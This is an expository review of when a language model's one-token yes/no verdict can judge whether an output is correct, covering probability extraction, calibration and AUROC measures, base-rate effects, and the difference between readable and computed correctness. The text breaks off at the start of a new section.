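# When a language model's one-token yes/no verdict can judge whether an output is correct

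## How a one-token verdict is read and how its reliability is measured

A user can show a large language model a question and an output, such as an answer to a history question, a worked sum or a short program, and ask whether the output is correct. If the model has to reply with a single token, without writing any reasoning first, its reply is a one-token verdict. The probability the model assigns to "Yes" at that point is the verdict confidence, which serves as a correctness score that takes little compute. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this score in 2022 as P(True), and researchers still use it as a baseline.

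A verifier is any model or program that scores whether a proposed output is correct, and a model that scores its own output performs self-verification. The one-token method takes little compute because the model generates only the verdict. It is harder to determine when the score is useful. A model that remembers the capital of Australia has the knowledge to reject "Sydney", but a wrong product of two six-digit numbers is hard to tell from the right one without doing the multiplication. Comparisons between such cases depend on how researchers extract the score and which measure of reliability they report, and either choice can change a result by as much as the differences being studied.

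### From a prompt to a probability

Language models handle text as tokens: words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. In a forward pass the prompt runs once through the network's fixed stack of layers, and the pass ends in one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

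p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w))

Here ℓ(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A model generates text one token at a time, appending each token to the text and running another forward pass to get the next, so a one-token verdict needs only one pass.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) use a typical procedure. They show a model a programming problem and a candidate program, ask whether the implementation is correct, and ask for a one-token answer, Yes or No. One of their two models, gpt-oss-20b, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they fill in the opening of its final answer to make the verdict come next. In preliminary runs, the model used a median of about 1,100 tokens per program when it was allowed to reason.

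The simplest score, which Campos and colleagues use, is the raw probability of "Yes" over the whole vocabulary. This score can be low even when "Yes" is much more likely than "No", because some of the probability can go to tokens that are neither answer. Suppose a model puts 0.30 on "Yes", 0.10 on "No" and 0.60 on openings such as "The" or "It". The raw score is 0.30, although "Yes" is three times as likely as "No".

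A second score looks only at the two answers:

score = σ(ℓ(True) − ℓ(False)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". In the leaking case, the same formula with "Yes" and "No" gives 0.75. If the logits are 3.0 for "True" and 1.0 for "False", their difference of 2.0 gives a score of 0.88.

Researchers often divide the logits by a constant, the temperature, before they convert them. A temperature of 2.5 shrinks the difference of 2.0 to 0.8, and the score drops from 0.88 to 0.69. Every other output's score moves toward 0.5 by the same rule, so the order of the outputs stays the same. However, temperature can change the order when outputs are ranked by the raw probability of "Yes". Suppose one output has logits of 3 for "Yes" and 2 for "No", with negligible probability on other tokens, and another has logits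 of 5 and 1, with a thousand other tokens at −2 each. Their raw probabilities of "Yes" are 0.73 and 0.52 at temperature 1, but 0.88 and above 0.99 at temperature 0.5, which reverses their order. Campos and colleagues therefore treat the temperature as a setting that they have to choose using data.

The same word can have several vocabulary entries, such as "yes", "Yes", and each of these with a leading space. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) replaces ℓ(True) in the formula with log Σ exp(ℓ(v)), summed over all one-token spellings v of "True", and does the same for "False". *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest logit in each set instead. The two methods can give opposite verdicts. If two spellings of "True" each have a logit of 2.0 and the only likely spelling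 of "False" has 2.5, the probability of "True" is 0.55 with the sum and 0.38 with the maximum.

Leaving out the spelling the model uses does far more damage. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, audited yes/no answers about images rather than verdicts on correctness, but the extraction step is the same. Their model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture, always writing "Yes" or "No" with a leading space. One readout instead compared lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space, two tokens the model never produced. On the hardest third of the questions, this readout turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers into yes, and the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell from 82.21 to 76.08. When they reused the first model's token IDs on two models with different vocabularies, even an eight-token version of the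 readout scored zero, while a readout built from each model's own vocabulary scored between 0.80 and 0.92 on all five models.

Translating "True" and "False" raises a similar difficulty, because in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi at least one of the two words usually spans several tokens, and its first token would be only part of the answer. Yeom and colleagues therefore wrote their instructions in six languages but kept the English words as the tokens to score.

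Below, "verdict confidence" means the probability the model gives to "Yes" or "True". A verdict confidence of 0.05 therefore means that the output is probably wrong, and also that the model gave "No" a high probability. Campos and colleagues use the term differently. They use the probability of "Yes" to predict whether a program is correct, and the probability of whichever answer the model gave to predict whether the verdict is correct. They call only the second probability "verdict confidence".

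### Signals that resemble the verdict

A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 85% sure". The model generates that percentage as text, so it need not match the probabilities inside the network, and it isn't obvious which number deserves more trust. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared stated confidence with the probability of an answer's own tokens for five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. This shifted the gap between the two scores by about as much as the gap itself, and reversed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. A claim that one kind of confidence is better than the other therefore applies to a particular way of measuring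 them.

The probability of an answer's own tokens also differs from a verdict. It measures how likely the model was to write those words, so it can be low for a correct answer in unusual phrasing. The score is either the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which favours short answers, or that sum divided by the number of tokens. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token scores higher than a four-token answer with 0.6 per token under the sum (total probabilities of 0.25 and 0.13), but lower under the average.

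Phalod tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions to see whether the extra pass for a verdict adds anything to these likelihoods, which a system that scores answer options already has. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's verdict separated its right answers from its wrong ones far better than the average likelihood did. The verdict's AUROC (defined below) was 0.886, against 0.555 for the likelihood, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the same model gained much less, from 0.593 to 0.667, and TinyLlama-1.1B's verdict scored 0.363, worse than guessing. The summed likelihood was often the stronger baseline on TruthfulQA. A paper that reports a good verdict score without a likelihood baseline omits the comparison practitioners most need.

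A hidden-state probe predicts whether an output is correct from the model's internal activations instead of its output token. The probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that reads the activations at the position where the verdict would appear. It uses the same forward pass as the verdict, but unlike the verdict, it has to be trained on outputs with correctness labels, and it may fail on outputs unlike its training examples.

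Finally, many systems let the model write a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in text) before giving its verdict. The last token may look identical to a one-token verdict, but the model has had hundreds of further passes to work on the problem and can use the text it wrote when it answers. Results for such verdicts therefore do not carry over to one-token verdicts.

### What people use the score for

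The most direct use of the score is deciding when to abstain. A system answers when the score is high and declines, or hands the case to a person, when it is low. Filtering applies the same rule to a batch of outputs. Campos and colleagues suggest something similar for code, with a score that takes little compute used to choose which programs get a more demanding check, such as running tests.

In best-of-N selection, a model produces N outputs for a problem and the system keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. Chi (2026), in *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, drew 64 solutions from each of two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for each of 140 hard mathematics problems. Taking the most frequent answer solved 27.1% of the problems for Qwen and 3.6% for Llama. At least one of the 64 solutions was correct for 52.9% of the problems for Qwen and 55.0% for Llama,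 so a perfect verifier would raise accuracy to those levels. An uninformative verifier would do no better than picking a solution at random.

A developer can also use the score as a reward in training, where each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Errors in the score are more dangerous here than in filtering, because training pushes the model toward outputs the verifier wrongly accepts.

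Each use requires access to token probabilities, which the newest commercial models mostly do not provide. OpenAI states in its guide to reasoning models that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept a reasoning effort of "none". These models always reason before they answer, in tokens that the interface does not show, so a developer cannot get a one-token verdict from them in the strict sense. GPT-5.5, an older model, still accepts "none", but that setting alone does not guarantee that the interface returns probabilities. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* states that parameter support differs by model.

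For the rest, the evidence is mostly what developers have posted on support forums, which may be out of date or specific to one account:

- In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* a developer quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". (Logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities.)
- Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, did obtain them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by switching reasoning off and asking for plain text, and got an empty list as soon as the output had to follow a fixed format.
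- GPT-4.1 nano, which does not reason first, returned them for a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, whose request asked for the 20 likeliest tokens.
- A Google customer reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash return none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, a page for developers who use Claude through OpenAI's software library, listed the logprobs field as "Ignored" in September 2025. The September 2026 version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, still states that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields. A developer can therefore ask for probabilities, receive none and see no error.

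When a model's one-token answer comes without its probability, researchers can get a rough estimate by sampling the answer a hundred times at temperature 1 and counting the "Yes" replies. If the true probability is 0.88, the estimate has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the check takes a hundred samples instead of one. Researchers mostly use open-weight models, whose logits anyone can read, which limits what the evidence covers. Phalod's models have 1 to 8 billion parameters, those of Yeom and colleagues have 3 to 14 billion, and those of Campos and colleagues have 20 and 30 billion. There is little public evidence on how well the largest current models would do without reasoning.

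### Measures of reliability

Every measure below compares scores with labels of which outputs are correct, and those labels can be wrong. Campos and colleagues run each program against a test suite. Chi checks whether the final answer matches the reference exactly. Yeom and colleagues first had another language model label the answers, then had people rate a sample. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the model had marked 66.0% of the sampled answers correct, while the human raters marked 37.9% correct. The team then labelled that benchmark by comparing the chosen option letter with the answer key. Under the original labels, the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions would have been 0.038 instead of 0.198.

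AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn correct output has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the change from 0.88 to 0.69 in the temperature example does not affect it.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among outputs with a score near 0.9, about nine in ten should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts outputs into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of outputs:

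ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |average score in b − share correct in b|

If a bin holds a fifth of all outputs, and those outputs have an average score of 0.9 but only 60% are correct, the bin adds 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06 to the expected calibration error. Yeom and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width and Phalod uses 10, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

A verifier with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. If half of all outputs are correct and the score is always 0.5, ECE is zero, but the score can't separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. A verifier can also rank outputs well and still be poorly calibrated, as often happens in practice. Yeom and colleagues tested ten models on three benchmarks and found calibration errors between 0.27 and 0.37 even on the benchmark where the scores ranked answers best. Changing only the language of the instruction that asked for the verdict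 shifted the error by up to 0.04. Matching the language of the answer to that of the question or the instruction improved ranking on two benchmarks but did not improve calibration on either. A developer with some labelled examples can often fix calibration by choosing a better temperature, but no temperature will improve the ranking under the two-answer score.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between each output's score and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and lower is better. Suppose that 69% of a group of outputs are correct. Giving each one a score of 0.69 yields an expected Brier score of 0.214. Giving each one 0.88 yields 0.250, the same as a constant score of 0.5, so overconfidence cancels the benefit of knowing that most of the outputs are correct. The expected Brier score is lowest when each output's score equals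 its true chance of being correct.

To score the verdict without its probability, researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct outputs the judge accepts and the share of incorrect outputs it rejects. Plain accuracy misleads when one class is rare. If 90% of outputs are correct, a judge that always answers "Yes" has 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases with the highest confidence scores. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the score threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage, and the area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it, with lower values better. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, Phalod found an AURC of 0.143 with the verdict as the score and 0.364 with the average likelihood. Single points on the curve are easier to act on, such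 as the error rate when the system answers half of the questions, or the highest coverage that keeps the error rate at or below 10%.

### The same judge at two base rates

The share of accepted outputs that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are correct, so neither AUROC nor balanced accuracy measures it.

A judge that accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones has a balanced accuracy of 80%. If half of 100 outputs are correct, it accepts 40 correct and 10 incorrect ones, so 80% of the outputs it accepts are correct. On a harder task where only 10 of 100 outputs are correct, it accepts 8 correct and 18 incorrect ones, so only 31% of the outputs it accepts are correct. The judge is no worse than before, but the percentage falls because incorrect outputs now outnumber correct ones nine to one.

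Odds make the pattern simple. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states it as a lemma:

odds of correctness after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate of correct outputs / acceptance rate of incorrect outputs)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The probability that an output is both correct and accepted is the base rate times the acceptance rate for correct outputs. The probability that it is both incorrect and accepted is one minus the base rate, times the acceptance rate for incorrect outputs. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that an accepted output is correct. For this judge, the ratio of the acceptance rates is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so acceptance multiplies the odds by 4. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, or 80%, and odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or 31%.

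How strongly a "Yes" indicates a correct output depends on the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct outputs to the rate for incorrect ones. If the two rates are equal, a "Yes" carries no information, however often the judge accepts correct outputs. *Variation in Verification* (2025) therefore measures both how often verifiers recognise correct solutions and how often they recognise incorrect ones. A user can raise the ratio by accepting only outputs whose verdicts have higher confidence. If a stricter threshold let through 40% of correct outputs and 4% of incorrect ones, the ratio would be 10 and 53% of the accepted outputs on the harder task would be correct, but 60% of the correct outputs would be rejected.

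Aksu also shows that likelihood ratios multiply when several verifiers judge the same output, provided their errors are independent given whether the output is correct. A second judge of the same quality would raise the odds from 4:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. Running the same prompt through the same model twice does not meet this condition, because the second pass yields the same logits. A model given two differently worded prompts would probably make most of the same mistakes on both.

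The base rate of correct outputs usually falls as problems get harder, so a filter that looks excellent on easy problems can pass mostly errors on hard ones, even if it accepts correct and incorrect outputs at the same two rates as before. Comparisons between domains should therefore use AUROC or those two rates, while deployment decisions should use the share of accepted outputs that are correct at the base rate expected in use.

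### Pooled and within-problem AUROC

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but it can mislead when outputs from different problems are pooled. Most studies collect several outputs for each of many problems and compute one AUROC over all of them, so a verifier can raise its AUROC by giving higher scores to outputs for easy problems.

Take two problems with ten outputs each. On the easy one 9 of the 10 are correct, on the hard one 1 of the 10. A judge that can only tell the easy problem from the hard one gives every output of the easy problem the same high score and every output of the hard problem the same low score. There are 10 correct and 10 incorrect outputs in all, and so 100 pairs:

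| Correct output comes from | Incorrect output comes from | Pairs | Which score is higher | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy problem | hard problem | 81 | the correct output's | 81 |
| easy problem | easy problem | 9 | neither (tie) | 4.5 |
| hard problem | hard problem | 9 | neither (tie) | 4.5 |
| hard problem | easy problem | 1 | the incorrect output's | 0 |

The credit comes to 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within-problem AUROC counts only pairs of outputs to the same problem. Here all of those pairs are ties, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.50. The judge's scores don't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones to the same problem.

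Knowing which questions are hard helps a system that abstains on them, but not best-of-N selection, which compares outputs for the same problem. When selection chooses between one correct and one incorrect output, its chance of picking the correct one is the within-problem AUROC.

Real verdicts show the same gap between pooled and within-problem AUROC. Campos and colleagues tested six ways of predicting whether a program is correct, including verdict confidence, with any training or tuning done in a different programming language from the test. Pooled AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, but within problems, every method that scores single programs had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64. For Qwen3-Coder, the probability of "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.755 pooled and 0.629 within problems, the best within-problem result of any method for that model. Much of the apparent skill came from identifying problems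 that the model tends to fail.

*Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, Chi's poster at the AI for Math workshop at ICML 2026, examines this kind of dependence on the test protocol. It mainly studies signals recorded while a model writes a solution, rather than the yes/no verdict. These are especially log-probabilities and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Earlier papers had reported AUROC values for such signals from 0.55 to above 0.80. Chi compared solutions to hard mathematics problems only with other solutions to the same problem, using problems with at least two correct and two incorrect solutions. Under this protocol, all twelve methods scored between roughly 0.60 and 0.75. The conference abstract describes this as a fall from 0.80 or more to 0.60–0.75.

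The fall is between other researchers' results and Chi's, and pooling alone does not explain it. In Chi's own data, final-token entropy scored lower when pooled, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57 for the two models, against 0.72 and 0.75 within problems. The difference comes from a second choice in the protocol. Within-problem scoring uses the labels to set the direction separately for each problem, counting either high or low entropy as a sign of correctness, whichever works better, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as 0.7. Even randomly shuffled labels score 0.58 to 0.60 under this rule. When Chi fixed one direction for all problems in advance, as any real user would have to, the AUROC for final-token entropy dropped to 0.47–0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

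Chi included P(True) as a comparison on 62 hard problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It scored 0.911, far above the entropy signals, but again with the direction chosen for each problem after seeing the labels. Chi reports a "flip rate" of 97.3% for it. If that is the share of problems on which the reversed direction worked better, then a higher probability of "True" went with wrong solutions on almost every problem. A model that systematically rates its wrong solutions above its correct ones would produce such a figure, and so would a reversed sign in the analysis code. Chi cautions against taking the 0.911 as evidence that P(True) would work with a direction fixed in advance.

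## Correctness that can be read and correctness that must be computed

Suppose a program starts with s = 0 and works through the list [2, 5, 1, 4, 6]. For each number x, it sets s to (3s + x) mod 7, the remainder of 3s + x after division by 7. A model has to judge the claim that the program ends with s = 2.

The claim is right, but nothing in the text distinguishes it from the claim that s ends at 5. Both numbers are possible remainders, and both occur in the list. A judge could reject a claimed result of 9 at sight, because a remainder after division by 7 is never above 6. To choose between 2 and 5, it has to run the program:

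| x | 3s + x | New s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 × 2 + 5 = 11 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 × 1 + 6 = 9 | 2 |

The claim is much easier to judge if it comes with this table. Each row follows from the row above by one multiplication, one addition and one remainder, so a judge can check the last row from the 1 in the row above it, without recomputing the earlier rows.

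### Counting the unwritten steps

An output's correctness is readable if a judge can determine it by comparing the output's meaning with the question, a supplied text or remembered knowledge. It is computed if the judge has to work out intermediate results that appear nowhere in the text.

The difference is a matter of degree, and depends on how many dependent steps lie between the text and the verdict and how many of those steps are written down. A step is dependent if it can't start until an earlier step has finished. The bare claim "s = 2" leaves a chain of five updates to work out. If the claim comes with the third value, 6, the longest unwritten chain has three updates, because a judge can check the steps from 0 to 6 and from 6 to 2 separately. With the full table, each check is a single update, however long the list is, and the judge then only has to confirm that every check succeeded.

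Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a similar quantity for neural networks, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between points that a person can interpret, such as the tokens the model reads and writes. To measure length, they break a computation into simple operations, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one, and count the operations along the longest path from input to output. Such a breakdown is called a circuit, and the length of its longest path is its depth. Many circuits can compute the same function, so they use the lowest depth among circuits of reasonable size.

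Taking the lowest depth makes a large difference to the modular sum. As coded, the program performs three operations per number, or 15 in a row. Multiplying everything out gives the same result by another route:

81 × 2 + 27 × 5 + 9 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 6 = 324, which leaves a remainder of 2

None of the products depends on another, so a circuit could compute them all at once, add the five terms in three rounds and take one remainder, for a depth of 5. For a list of a thousand numbers, the code's depth would be 3,000 and the circuit's would be 12. A model that has learned the shortcut therefore needs less depth than the number of steps in the code suggests. However, even the shortcut has to use the whole list, because raising any one of the five numbers by 1 changes the final remainder. A judge that ignores one of them can't rule out any of the seven possible results.

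Other computations may have no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) conjectures that several kinds of problem are inherently serial, including answering mathematical questions and simulating cellular automata (grids of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule). The conjecture concerns the general problem, so a parallel method might still solve most of the cases that occur in practice, or come close enough to be useful. The number of unwritten steps is therefore a reasonable guide to how hard a type of output is to judge, but it can be badly wrong for a particular output.

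### Solutions that show their steps

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) formally describes what it means to check a written solution. The verifier receives the problem and the steps so far, and outputs YES if the latest step is a legitimate inference from what comes before it. Running it on each step in order leads to either accepting the whole solution or finding the first faulty step. Their later paper, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), states the underlying assumption that a verifier can check each step locally, given the problem and the preceding steps.

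Suppose a solution to the modular sum lists the values 2, 4, 5, 5, 0. Only the third step is wrong, since 3 × 4 + 1 leaves a remainder of 6, not 5. The last two values follow correctly from the ones before them, but the result is still wrong. A one-token verdict on the whole solution has to reflect one wrong step among four correct ones, whereas the procedure of Balcan and colleagues produces a separate verdict on each step.

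Correct arithmetic in every line isn't enough either. A solution that overlooks the 1 in the list gets the values 2, 4, 2 and 5, so its result is 5. Each line is a true statement about remainders, so a judge has to compare the lines with the list to catch the error. Both papers also note that their verifiers do not certify that a solution makes progress. A solution that stopped after the second row would contain only valid steps but not answer the question.

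Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often solutions contain such errors, using synthetic school-mathematics problems that let them check every step with a program. They trained models of 124 million parameters on correct solutions and tested them on problems longer than those in training. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution. More than half of these solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step did not use the quantities that the problem prescribed. In one example, a step adds the wrong quantity, but that quantity happens to have the same value as the right one, so the total is correct. The models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. Still, an output can have a correct answer and an incorrect solution, so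 a prompt that asks for a verdict has to specify which of the two to judge.

A long solution can also make the judge's task harder. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that evaluating a chain of reasoning typically takes more ability than judging a final answer, because the judge has to verify many intermediate steps. It also warns that the judge can be persuaded by reasoning it should be checking. Both points are compatible with the modular sum, where written steps give the judge more to check but shorten the longest chain it has to work out, which helps more than the extra checking hurts. For a claim about the capital of Australia, a page of reasoning saves the judge almost no work and adds many sentences that could be wrong.

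### Readable code and computed prose

It is tempting to treat prose as readable and code as computed, but both kinds of correctness occur in both formats.

A recalled fact, such as the capital of Australia, is the simplest readable case, because the model only has to retrieve one name and compare it with another. The claim "The capital of the country that hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics is Canberra" is slightly closer to the computed end, because the model must first retrieve "Australia", which is not in the text. Whether a claim is readable also depends on the judge's memory. A model that never learned the capital of Bhutan can't check a claim about it by recall. A model that has memorized 7 × 8 = 56 can recall the answer instead of computing it.

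A judge that is given a source does not have to recall the facts, but it cannot always check a claim by reading alone. If a company report gives sales of 4,150 for one year and 4,648 for the next, the judge can see that sales rose, but it has to calculate to confirm that they rose by 12%.

A judge usually has to compute whether a bare numerical answer is correct, because the working is missing. With a reference answer, the judge can read off correctness instead. If the reference answer is 2, it only has to compare two digits. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this approach for trivia and for difficult science and medical questions, giving a language model the correct answer and the proposed one and having it reply YES or NO. For mathematics, the paper uses a program that tests whether two expressions are equivalent, and for code, it runs the tests supplied with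 each problem.

When code plainly ignores its specification, a judge can see the error without tracing any values. For example, the task may ask for remainders modulo 7 while the program contains "mod 5", or ask for a sorted list while the program returns its input unchanged. One such mismatch is enough to reject a program, but a program with no visible mismatch can still fail, for instance on an empty list. Code benchmarks contain both visible errors and errors that emerge only when the program runs, and the test-suite labels that Campos and colleagues use do not distinguish between them. A verdict could therefore score above chance on such a benchmark by catching only the visible errors.

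Judging an answer to a logic puzzle can require a chain of deductions, even though the puzzle contains no code. Suppose five runners finish a race without ties. Ana finished before Ben, Dana directly after Ben, Cal directly after Dana, and Eve last. The claim "Cal finished fourth" is correct, but a judge has to combine all the clues to confirm it. If the answer gives the full order (Ana, Ben, Dana, Cal, Eve), the judge can check it against one clue at a time, just as it can check each row of the table for the modular sum. These checks show that the order fits the clues, but showing that no other order fits requires a further argument, unless the puzzle guarantees a unique solution.

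A judge has to count words to check a word limit. All the evidence is on the page and easy to understand, but the total isn't stated. The judge could count parts of the text in parallel and add up the results, but the total has to be exact, at least near the limit. If the limit is 100 words, a rough sense of length is enough to reject a reply of 300 words, but not one of 104.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files and running programs, and its log records what it did. If the log includes test output, such as "3 failed, 44 passed", running the tests has already done the computation, and a judge can read whether the program is correct as far as the tests cover it. The judge still has to distinguish real test output from the agent's claim that the tests passed. It also has to check whether the agent changed the program after the last test run, which can mean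 following a long series of edits.

A verification system can therefore do better by sorting individual steps than by sorting whole domains. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that does this with written solutions. For computation steps, the system evaluates the mathematical expressions and compares the results with the values stated in the solution. For a deduction in words, it gives a language model the premises, the rule and the conclusion, and asks only whether the conclusion follows. The solution passes the step-by-step check only if every step passes.

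### Ease of checking and objectivity

Computer scientists often say that checking a solution is easier than finding one. For example, finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The formal version concerns two classes of yes/no problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

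However, that multiplication has intermediate results that the claim does not include. A certificate that is "easy to check" in this sense limits the total number of steps in the check, but not how many must happen one after another. The modular sum needs no certificate, because an ordinary computer can run the program, but a model may still find it hard to judge in one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems solvable in polynomial time have no low-depth circuit, such as planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Checking a certificate can also involve a long chain of steps that depend on one another. If the certificate is lengthened to record every intermediate state of the check, as in the standard proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, each entry needs only a local check.

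Research on language models often appeals to the same asymmetry. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can often recognise correct reasoning that they can't reliably produce, and that shallow networks can often do the verifying. This is plausible when the reasoning is there to check. Given only an answer such as "s = 2", the verifier has to do most of the work that the solver did.

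The distinction between objective and subjective tasks is a separate one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) classifies tasks by how far the input could reduce uncertainty about the right output. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code are "fully verifiable" because the input determines the answer. Factual questions are "ideally verifiable" because they have a definite answer but the input may omit information needed to find it. Creative writing is "unverifiable" because the right output depends partly on taste.

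The scheme concerns how reliably a model can generate outputs. It was not built to predict a judge's accuracy, and a task in a higher category can be harder to judge than one in a lower category. The modular sum is in the top category, but a judge has to compute the answer to check it, while a trivia question is one category lower and can be judged by reading if the model remembers the answer. Readable and computed correctness both presuppose that an output is either correct or incorrect, which may not hold for a question like whether a poem is moving.

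### The hypothesis and how it could fail

One-token verdicts may work when correctness can be read from the output and fail when it must be computed, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and no room to write down intermediate results. Since this distinction is one of degree, it is easier to defend the graded hypothesis that the verdict's within-problem AUROC falls toward 0.5 as the longest unwritten chain of steps grows.

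A short search found no paper that states this hypothesis outright, though it could easily have missed one. The closest is *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares judges with and without extended reasoning. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all of which can run in either mode. The models had to choose the better of two responses on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and coding. It helped little on knowledge and safety, and sometimes made the judge worse there.

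Two of their examples closely match this distinction. In a problem about counting factors of 7, the judge without extended reasoning preferred a solution that missed the second factor in 49, while the reasoning judge worked out the total of 8 and chose correctly. On the question of why Mars looks red, both judges preferred the answer naming iron oxide to the one naming copper oxide.

The study tests a weaker claim than the hypothesis, though. Its "non-reasoning" judges wrote a short explanation before choosing, so their verdicts were not one-token. They also compared two responses instead of judging one. The study's subject categories only roughly separate correctness that can be read from correctness that must be computed. The knowledge questions in one of the benchmarks are college-level and include physics, where an answer may well need calculation.

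Zhang and colleagues also tried having the model sort the cases itself, by answering in one word whether it needed to reason before judging. All three model sizes answered yes in more than 99% of cases, so the answers could not separate cases where correctness can be read from those where it must be computed.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) offers indirect support. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge improved it less in categories where more of the questions needed reasoning to evaluate. The comparison covers only five categories and measures how much training helped, not how accurate one-token verdicts were.

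Some evidence suggests that judges can still make confident errors when correctness can be read. *VERDI* (2026) examines judges on FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against evidence, where correctness should be largely readable. In 95% of the judges' errors, the token probabilities put their confidence above 0.999. The paper attributes many of the errors to misread evidence and to claims near the boundary between two labels. These judges wrote out their checks first, so the result does not directly concern one-token verdicts. Their confidence could also still rank judgements well if it was even higher for correct ones.

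Several findings would count against the hypothesis:

- One-token verdicts reliably separate right from wrong results for long modular sums that the model has not seen before, with no working shown.
- Verdicts are near chance on claims that an attached text plainly confirms or contradicts.
- Writing out the intermediate values does not improve verdicts on long sums.
- Whether an output is prose or code predicts the verdict's reliability better than the number of unwritten steps does.

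The modular sum suits such a test because an experimenter can lengthen the list without changing anything else. For each list, the model would judge the right result and a wrong one drawn at random from the other six remainders, so that it can't tell them apart by size. If the experiment adds working, the wrong results need working too, with one faulty step, or the model could accept any result that comes with working. Restating the sums in prose, as turns of a dial with seven positions, would show how much the format matters.

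The hypothesis can also become impossible to refute if researchers explain every failure on a fact by saying the model didn't know it, and every success on a calculation by saying it found a shortcut. They can guard against this by classifying the items before collecting any verdicts. For facts, they can first check that the model answers the question correctly when asked directly. For calculations, they can use new numbers and wrong answers that resemble the right ones.

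## One model's verdicts compared across trivia, arithmetic and code

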